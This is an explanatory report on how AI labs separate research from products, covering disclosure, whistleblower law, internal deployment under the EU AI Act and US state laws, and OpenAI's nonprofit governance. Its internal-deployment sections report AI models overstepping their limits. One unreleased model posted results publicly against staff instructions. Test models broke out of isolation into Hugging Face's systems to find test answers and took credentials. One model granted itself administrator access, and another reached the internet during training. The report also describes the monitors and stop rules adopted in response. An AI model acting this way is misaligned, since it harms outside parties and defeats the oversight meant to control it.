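Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the rate of universities. Inaccurate answers drive customers away, so this fits the theory that commercial interests guide research. The theory explains less well why companies rarely wrote about persuasion and sycophancy, because universities, which don't sell chatbots, wrote about them just as rarely.

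A keyword search also misses relevant papers that use other words, and the collection excludes system cards, in which companies describe a new model's risks and tests. Publication records also leave out research that companies did but didn't publish. For instance, DeepMind's output of papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, which Strauss and colleagues attribute to competition and to its new responsibility for Gemini. Its researchers could still have been doing as much basic research as before and publishing less of it.

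### The transparency index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google six and Anthropic five. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to the bottom two places in 2025.

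Part of the fall may come from the 2025 edition's revised indicators and its addition of companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing it used to train its model, but it did not do so in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

Companies disclosed least about training data, the computing used for training and how customers use their models. The index's questions about how developers allocate computing cover some of what an outsider would need to separate research from product work. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to other companies, and in 2025 companies that sell to businesses were much more open than those that sell to consumers. A newer rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer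 2026* (2026), ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, but it measures safety rather than disclosure.

### What employees may disclose

Most AI researchers sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid them to reveal confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids even criticism that reveals no secrets. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and risked losing shares worth nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

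Trade secrecy is harder to object to, and it covers most of the evidence that would settle the argument over computing resources. To prove that an experiment lost chips to ChatGPT, a researcher would have to reveal what the experiment was and how many chips it had.

In 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers for alleged leaking (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). In the autumn of 2026 it fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said that they had violated policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security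 incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes all three were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI hasn't explained what the three shared, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Either way, employees who don't know what they are allowed to share have reason to say less, even to evaluators the company has invited in.

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private-sector employees. Sayidali and colleagues explain that a federal act protects government staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, while most state laws protect private-sector employees only when they report a breach of the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who warn about AI risks even when no law has been broken, but only if the risk is catastrophic, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries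 or $1 billion in damage. According to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments also narrowed the group of employees who qualify. The final text covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents.

Legal protection in California also depends on whom an employee tells. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the state protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to the press or private organisations. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Bullock and agrees that the three researchers probably wouldn't qualify for protection.

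Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend the "substantial and specific" danger standard to AI companies' employees. Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed a similar amendment to the annual defence bill that would also cover contractors. Congress had passed neither by late August. Even the Grassley bill would do little for a researcher who wanted to reveal that a company had moved computers from long-term research to ChatGPT, because such a move is ordinarily neither illegal nor a danger to the public.

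## Models used inside companies before release, and the laws that apply

AI companies use their models internally before releasing them. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it, as Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. A release date is therefore an imperfect border between research and products, though it seems better than a budget or a job title because outsiders can see it.

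Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, has continued with newer models, according to system cards quoted by Pistillo. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes staff using several snapshots, or saved versions, during late training, with use widening over time. Anthropic wrote that it had used versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before release, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 mentions internal use of a pre-final version. METR estimated in May 2026 that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

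Some of this use is ordinary commercial work. A model that writes code for a paid app is helping to make something for sale, even if no customer ever uses the model itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve made Google's data centres more efficient and improved the training of the models it runs on.

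Internal use differs from a public preview in more than the number of users. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often give researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal model may be able to read private code, change experimental code or start training runs. Employees are easier to trust than anonymous customers, which is a reason to relax safeguards against misuse, but a weaker reason to relax safeguards against mistakes by the model.

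An unreleased model can also affect people outside the company. In 2026 OpenAI internally tested an unreleased model built to work alone for long periods. The test used a public benchmark where people compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better method. Staff had told it to post the results only to the company's internal Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions instead and submitted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but people competing on the benchmark had already seen it. Several later record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing.

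### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks, and it ran the test on computers that were supposed to be isolated. But the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it publicly. About a week later, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, were responsible. On July 28 it clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. Later findings identified the prototype as the main cause of the intrusion. Because OpenAI did not plan to release the prototype, a rule that applied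 only from release would never have covered it.

OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models had downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and gained access to credentials and some internal data. They had also entered other outsiders' systems, including those of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. In a separate test, a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release, gave itself administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

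OpenAI acknowledged that it could have responded earlier to some of the warning signs. About two months before the breach, an internal team saw models reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the employees on call, who had the power to stop the test, decided to let it continue.

Most of the public details come from OpenAI, which had reasons to present its response favourably. But Hugging Face investigated its own servers, OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of events, and METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation but argued that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety.

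In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also broken into real systems during tests before release. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI tightened its controls immediately, accepting that this would slow its research. On August 18 it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited as reasons the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in the company's safety rules. Axios reported that Astra's release would also be late.

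A failure in testing a prototype that was never for sale contributed to delays in training OpenAI's commercial models. The two kinds of work used the same research systems, which OpenAI had to fix for both.

OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company announced that a suspect process would stop if staff could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

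On September 20, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. Either the 30-minute rule did not yet cover that job or staff did not follow it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. These details come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI has since built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

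### The reviews between research, staff use and release

Under OpenAI's three-stage scheme, set out in November 2026, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The details in the table come from 日本時事新聞's report.

| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI does before or during the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no live internet access | Monitors all use of frontier models and keeps testing the isolation |
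| Internal deployment | Staff's ordinary work, with access to the internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | Tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can follow what it is doing; adds the same filters against cyber and biological misuse as in public products |
| Release | Products for individuals and organisations | Runs more safety tests and reviews alerts from staff use; arranges outside tests for the most capable models |

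OpenAI described the move from research to internal deployment as a major change in risk, because the model's actions can then directly affect the company's own systems. The most important step in this scheme is moving the model off isolated computers, which may happen well before the model is released, or even if it never is.

Research with unreleased models can be riskier than public use in some respects, because the models have not finished their safety training and researchers may run them on a larger scale than customers do. OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

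These rules are stricter than OpenAI's position a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) asked five companies what safety testing they required before broad internal use. OpenAI replied that models that had reached Critical capability, or were expected to, would need extra safeguards during development, and that it had no such models. Another company reported no formal requirements for internal deployment, and a third said it put the same effort into managing risk for internal and external use.

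By September 2026, OpenAI had introduced a mandatory alignment test for Astra before wider internal use. The test checks whether the model acts as its developers intend. OpenAI's head of global affairs described it in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

On paper, OpenAI now has a formal decision between stages, which is one way to separate research from products. The company writes the tests and judges the results itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, under the oversight of the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which the outside groups Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company.

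Even with these reviews, internal deployment is both research and ordinary work, because an engineer who asks the model to fix a bug also supplies test results.

### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there. It does not explicitly include or exclude internal use. In a commentary, Pistillo sets out the arguments for both readings and concludes that the Act probably covers most internal use, but that the question remains open.

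His main argument relies on Article 3(11), which defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". The definition doesn't require a customer, so on an ordinary reading, an American lab that gives its Paris engineers a new coding assistant is supplying a system for its own use there.

Pistillo finds further support in other parts of the Act. A "deployer" is anyone using an AI system under their own authority, which could include a lab with staff in Europe. The Act also applies to foreign companies when people in the EU use a system's output. It could therefore apply if a lab ran an unreleased research system in California and sent the results to its researchers in Europe.

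A less convincing argument is that a lab might be placing a system on the market just by using it in its own business. Pistillo borrows this reading from other EU rules, including a deforestation regulation that covers goods traders use in their own businesses. He admits that it strains the natural meaning of the words. It would also remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

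The argument that the Act doesn't apply is stronger for a model alone than for a system, which is a model together with the software around it. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service, but for general-purpose models it lists only placing them on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A lab could argue that its unreleased model is outside the Act, even if the system that uses it is covered.

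Pistillo answers with Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles. Under this recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Engineers can do little with a bare model, so nearly every internal deployment would involve such a system. He adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

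That answer has two weaknesses. A recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it. Recital 97 also makes an exception for models used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The model argument is therefore weaker than the argument from "own use", which rests on the articles themselves.

### The exemptions for research and testing

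Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development on a system or model, whatever its purpose, before it is placed on the market or put into service.

The scope of the Article 2(8) exemption depends on whether a company's own internal use of a system counts as putting it into service. If it does, the exemption ends when staff start using the system. If it doesn't, a lab could use a model for years and the exemption would still apply.

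Even on Pistillo's reading, this exemption would probably have covered much of the work behind the Hugging Face incident, because the prototype was under test and OpenAI did not intend to sell it. Other laws could still apply to the damage. Under Recital 25 of the AI Act, researchers should also follow recognised ethical and professional standards.

The words "sole purpose" make Article 2(6) narrow, because a frontier model that writes both research code and product code has two purposes. Recital 25 confirms that other systems used for research and development remain covered by the Act. It also mentions "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research, without defining either. Pistillo infers that the Article 2(6) exemption applies only to research that is not aimed at products.

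He looks for the missing definitions in REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which exempts scientific research from some of its requirements. REACH defines scientific research as experiments, analysis or research done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. It has a separate category for product and process research, which includes developing a substance further and scaling up its production in a pilot plant or full-size factory. Whether work counts as scientific research therefore depends on both the amount of the substance and the purpose of the work.

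Applied to AI, this would class small, controlled studies of how models work as scientific research. One of Pistillo's examples is OpenAI's research on models similar in design to the outdated GPT-2, in which it trained the models so that their internal computations were easier to understand. Another is research in which scientists deliberately train models to misbehave so that they can study the problem. Research on using chips more efficiently, or on fixing weaknesses in current products through training, would be product-oriented. Using an AI system to design a more capable successor would probably be product-oriented too.

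The comparison gives the exemption a sensible basis, but Pistillo himself raises objections to both criteria, size and purpose. Scientific research can be enormous, as at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's data protection law treats privately funded and applied research of any size as scientific. Purpose is also hard to apply, because a new learning method that begins as pure science may become the basis of the next commercial model.

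Chemicals law also limits research quantities by weight, which an inspector can measure, whereas the AI Act sets no maximum amount of computing for scientific research. The chemicals-law concept of "controlled conditions" may be easier to apply to AI. The EU's chemicals agency interprets it as measures that minimise or control the exposure of people and the environment. By that standard, OpenAI's July test did not take place under controlled conditions, although its designers intended it to.

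A company might also get around the narrow wording. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models". Pistillo notes that a lab might build a research-only system around a general-purpose model and claim the exemption for the system, even though it made the model for many other uses. He leaves open whether that would work.

### How publishing a model could end the exemption

Wernick and Meding warn in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2026; argument first made in 2025) that a research model could lose its exemption from the Act when its makers publish it. This problem affects university researchers rather than companies that keep their models secret.

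Their reasoning starts from Article 2(6), which covers putting a system into service but doesn't mention placing it on the market. A research group can build a model and use it in its own experiments under the exemption. The group may then upload the model to GitHub or Hugging Face alongside a paper, as major machine-learning conferences encourage. A free release can still count as making the model available on the market, so not charging for it doesn't protect the group. The exemption for work before market entry would also end with the upload.

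The main uncertainty is whether the group uploaded the model "in the course of a commercial activity", which the definition also requires. Wernick and Meding think the phrase is ambiguous. A university that publishes a model so that others can check its results has a good argument that this isn't commercial activity. The argument is harder for a company's research unit to make, especially if the company sells related products. The Act also has exceptions for open-source AI and imposes its heavier duties only on certain categories, so a university that publishes a model doesn't automatically fall under all the rules that apply to a company such as Google.

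Wernick and Meding want clearer rules for publishing research, but they recognise that generous exemptions could help companies avoid their obligations. If they are right about publication, and if courts reject Pistillo's view of own use, the law could perversely impose duties on a university that publishes a modest model but not on a company that keeps a much stronger one for its staff.

According to the EU's Interoperable Europe portal, stakeholders have asked the European Commission to clarify how the research exemptions work in practice, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products. That would help drug developers, but it might not settle whether an AI lab's coding assistant is in service.

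### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The state laws more clearly apply to internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also explicitly covers internal use. Kwon and Casper compared the two laws as they stood in January 2026.

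| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Confidential risk summaries every quarter |
| Review of the developer's safety framework | Every year | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Developers must register, but not their internal models |
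| Whistleblower protection in the act | For some employees | None |
| Independent check of the reports | None | None |

Officials would learn of an incident sooner under New York's shorter deadline, and they could use the state's register to see which companies to expect reports from. California offers more help to an employee who thinks a report is wrong, and that employee may be the only person likely to correct it if there is no independent check.

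Both laws leave important terms undefined, including "extensively", which helps determine when internal use triggers duties. A developer has to decide for itself where extensive use begins between a trial by five engineers and daily use by 5,000.

Quarterly reports also suit a finished product better than a model in development, because a lab may replace an internal version within days. Anthropic's staff, for example, used several snapshots of Opus 4.6. Kwon and Casper found that neither state defines which changes require an updated disclosure before the next report is due, so officials might read an accurate summary of a version that staff no longer use.

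The two acts still go further on internal use than the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025. The bill would let regulators request code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but its enforcement provisions would apply only after a company released a system. OpenAI has supported both state laws and now also wants mandatory national rules.

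### One unreleased model under three laws

Suppose an American lab large enough to be covered by both state laws finishes training a general-purpose model in March 2027. In April it builds the model into a coding assistant, and 300 engineers in San Francisco, New York and Paris begin using it to write code for the lab's paid chatbot. The lab hasn't decided whether to release the model.

The EU exemption for research and testing would probably cover the work up to March. From April, the Paris engineers would be using the assistant for the lab's own business in the EU, so on Pistillo's reading the lab would have put it into service there. Article 2(6) would not exempt the lab, because writing code for a paid chatbot isn't scientific research.

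But bringing the assistant under the Act might not change much by itself. The heaviest duties for AI systems apply to high-risk uses, such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, which don't include ordinary software development. The rules for general-purpose models matter more here. They require the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

Those rules would apply only if the model counted as placed on the market. The lab could argue that Recital 97's exception covers the assistant because it isn't essential to providing the chatbot, since engineers could write the chatbot's code without it. A regulator could reply that if AI writes 90% of the code, the assistant has become essential. Both positions are reasonable, and the answer might change as the engineers come to depend on the assistant.

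Moving the Paris engineers to San Francisco would weaken the EU's claim but might not end it. The chatbot's European customers would still be running code that the model wrote, and a regulator could argue that this code is output used in the Union. Pistillo gives a narrower example, in which a company shares research results with its European staff.

In California, the lab would have to assess and manage any catastrophic risk from the engineers' use of the model and cover that risk in its quarterly summaries. The lab could conclude that a coding assistant with limited access poses little such risk, and the state would receive that conclusion without the underlying test data. The RAISE Act would require similar reports, at least for use in New York. If the lab had no staff in New York and did not offer the model there, it could argue that the act did not apply to this use.

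None of the three laws would require the lab to get a regulator's permission before the engineers started work in April, whereas a drug company needs permission before it tests a new drug on people. The lab could go ahead if it judged the risks acceptable.

Suppose that in June the assistant enters a supplier's database without permission and copies confidential files. If the incident were serious enough to meet the states' definitions, the lab would have to report it to officials within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, but the supplier might not be told. Lehane has called for a separate duty to give prompt written notice to organisations whose protected systems a model enters during development or testing. Lawmakers would have to extend that duty to ordinary staff use for it to help this supplier.

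## OpenAI's structure on paper

A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can halt a release even if the release would be legal. OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware confirm that power and set out most of the nonprofit's other rights over the business. OpenAI made these agreements as it adopted its third legal structure in ten years.

### The charity and the capped-profit company

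The certificate of incorporation that OpenAI (2017) sent to California's charity regulator shows that OpenAI, Inc. began in Delaware in December 2015 as a "non-stock corporation", with no shares to sell. Its charitable purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

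In 2019 the nonprofit created a capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, beneath it. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the cap for its first investors at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. It negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round. According to the online post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now".

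The nonprofit also managed this company. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as those about payouts. Not For Private Gain adds that the company's operating agreement put the mission above everything else.

OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology didn't cover AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI under these terms, the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that this is no longer so. The nonprofit now has general powers over directors and safety, but no special right over AGI.

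### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the capped-profit company into a PBC that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would have hired its own staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. It would have owned shares in the PBC but had no more power over it than any other minority shareholder. Press reports the following month put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

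OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control in May 2025. In its letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit's board had decided this after consulting civic leaders and the offices of the California and Delaware attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the officials more of the credit, attributing the change to "engagement and prompting" by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, who had opened a review in October 2024.

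OpenAI may also have wanted to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit for that purpose. Such rights protect the sitting directors from investors, whether or not the directors use them for the mission.

### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025. Investors and employees exchanged their capped interests for ordinary shares in OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The percentages below are from OpenAI. The values assume the company was worth $500 billion, as OpenAI's figures for the Foundation's stake imply.

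| Shareholder | Share of OpenAI Group | Approximate value | Directors it can appoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | All |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion | None |
| Employees, former employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | None |

Microsoft owned slightly more of the company than the Foundation did but could not appoint any directors. The Foundation's control comes from separate Class N stock, which carries the right to choose the board. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its whole 26% and still control the board. They belong to a coalition critical of OpenAI and want the company to explain this clearly to investors.

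According to OpenAI's own description of its structure, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. Selling shares to the public will dilute the Foundation's percentage stake but won't by itself transfer the Class N stock. Claims that the nonprofit lost control in 2026 are therefore wrong. When the company filed confidentially for a share sale in June, Fortune (2026) described it as still "technically under the control of a nonprofit". The business beneath the nonprofit has been for-profit since 2019, so calling OpenAI a for-profit company doesn't mean the nonprofit has gone.

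The Foundation could lose control by giving up its Class N stock. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) leaves that decision to the Foundation's board.

Despite its name, the Foundation is not a private foundation under American tax law. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies as a public charity. The distinction matters because a private foundation and its insiders together generally can't own more than 20% of a business's voting stock.

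### A return cap compared with a 26% stake

Suppose a single investor puts $10 billion into an AI company that a charity controls, and the company eventually pays out its whole value. Under a cap of ten times the investment, the investor receives the first $100 billion and the charity receives the rest. Under a shareholding like OpenAI's, the charity receives 26% of all payouts and the investor receives 74%.

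| Value of the company | Charity's payoff under the cap | Charity's payoff with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The charity gets more from shares if the company is a modest success and far more under the cap if it is an enormous one. If the company is worth V and the investor can receive at most C, the charity gets 0.26V from its shares, or V − C under the cap once V exceeds C. The two amounts are equal when V is C ÷ 0.74, or about $135 billion in this example. With the 100-times cap that OpenAI gave its first investors, C would be $1 trillion and the two amounts would be equal at about $1.35 trillion.

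OpenAI had many investors with different caps on their returns, and it hasn't published the total of those caps. The nonprofit also reportedly owned about 2% of the old company directly. At a company value of $500 billion, a 26% stake is worth $130 billion. Leaving the 2% aside, the nonprofit would have received more than that under the old structure only if all the capped claims totaled less than $370 billion.

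A cap on investor returns is worth something to the nonprofit even if it would pay nothing at the company's current value, because the company might one day be worth much more. The people who designed OpenAI's cap wanted most of the value to benefit everyone if that happened, but under the new terms most of it would go to other shareholders. OpenAI's best reply is that investors would not have put in enough money under a cap for the company to become that valuable.

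The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, which would make up part of the difference. It pays out if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the higher the price is then, the more shares the Foundation receives. OpenAI describes the extra shares only as "significant". Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could tempt the nonprofit to favour speed over caution. The warrant does seem to give the nonprofit a reason to want a high share price, but less reason to favour speed, because by OpenAI's description the payout depends on the price in 2040.

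Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that, according to a tax filing, the Foundation ended 2025 with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. Those rights are presumably the warrant. The nonprofit had started the year with about $14 million.

Critics dispute whether the exchange was fair. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a deal at market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Aguilar and Bracy object that no independent appraiser confirmed the price, and think a court could still order OpenAI to hand over more equity. The nonprofit's board did have independent financial advisers, and Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal. But Delaware's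 announcement gives no valuation of what the nonprofit gave up, so outsiders can't check the bank's work.

### Appointing and removing directors

California's memorandum is a contract between Bonta's office and the nonprofit. Neither can end it alone, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. Delaware attached similar conditions to its decision not to object to the recapitalization.

Under both sets of terms, only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. Not For Private Gain found that the Group's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though they can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

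This is a smaller threat to the Foundation than it sounds. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a dismissal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. But the protection would weaken as the company issued more shares. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15%, holders of about 78% of the other shares could approve a dismissal without its support.

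A more serious weakness is that the two boards have almost the same members. OpenAI lists eight Foundation directors, including Altman, and at the recapitalization seven of them also sat on the Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Both states required a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year.

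The Foundation's board can replace the Group's directors, but in November 2025 seven of its eight members also sat on the Group's board, so they would have been deciding whether to replace themselves. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on the separate duties they owe to each. Most of the Group's directors must be independent of management, but the Group's board decides who counts as independent.

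### Decisions that need the nonprofit's consent

According to California's memorandum, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or corporate governance guidelines, sell itself or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, or change its own rules in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder. It also needs approval to create other shares with voting rights on directors, except Class B shares, which it can use to buy other companies.

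These rights protect the nonprofit's position well, but they cover little of what the company does from day to day. They do not cover budgets, prices, lobbying or the division of computing between long-term research and ChatGPT. If Altman moved half the research computers to the product teams, the Foundation's consent rights would not apply, and its directors could intervene only by persuading or replacing the Group's board.

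That is a large change from the capped-profit company, which the nonprofit managed directly. On ordinary business, the Foundation is now more like a controlling shareholder that picks the directors and leaves them to run the company.

### The shared mission and the safety rule

OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation and must publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will follow. In the Charter, OpenAI commits that if another careful, well-intentioned project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Not For Private Gain welcomes this but warns that the promise doesn't legally bind the company, because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

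The Group's directors have the usual balancing duty of a PBC's directors, except that on safety and security they may consider only the mission. The Group's certificate applies this rule to every decision of the Safety and Security Committee and to the Group board's decisions on safety and security.

A lot therefore depends on whether a decision counts as one about safety. For example, if a new model is good at finding weaknesses in software, the directors may consider revenue when they set its price but not when they decide whether its safeguards are adequate. Deciding whether to launch it this month or next involves both revenue and safety, and Aguilar and Bracy complain that the company's articles don't define "safety and security decisions".

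Directors who consider only the mission can still disagree. One might want to delay the model because it could help criminals, while another might argue that the public would benefit from it or that a delay would help a less careful competitor. Directors can even present the need to earn money for future research as part of the mission. The rule bars them from openly weighing shareholders' profits against safety, but it would be hard to prove in court that a director who spoke only about humanity was thinking about the share price.

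### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair can't sit on OpenAI Group's board. The committee is responsible for overseeing safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". It can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds.

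Both attorneys general insisted that the committee remain with the nonprofit. California also required a contract between the Foundation and the Group that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to send the contract to Bonta's office and must give notice before making any material change to the committee's authority.

Part of the committee's remit is set out in a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on September 15, 2024. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the resolution. The memorandum also describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and outsiders can't easily find out what that practice was.

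### Whether its power reaches a model used only by staff

The research prototype involved in July's Hugging Face break-in is a good test of these terms, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the incident the most significant test yet of the nonprofit's oversight.

The committee's oversight clearly covers a model like that. "Development" would mean little if it excluded models in training, and "deployment" can include internal deployment.

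It is less certain whether the committee could have stopped the work. The only stopping power named in the memorandum is halting a release, which would not apply to a prototype that nobody plans to release. A lawyer for the company could argue that "up to and including" makes halting a release the strongest step the committee can take, so it cannot order staff to stop training or using a model. The reference to earlier practice would support that argument if the committee had previously reviewed only launches.

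The broader reading is more convincing. The committee can require "mitigation measures" in connection with development, and the obvious measures at that stage are to isolate a model, restrict who uses it or pause its training. The approval right covers the Group's actions on safety and security and isn't limited to releases. OpenAI's three-stage scheme from November 2026 also puts the reviews before internal use under the committee's oversight. So the committee can probably stop staff from using a research model, though this depends on interpretation, unlike its explicit power to stop a public release.

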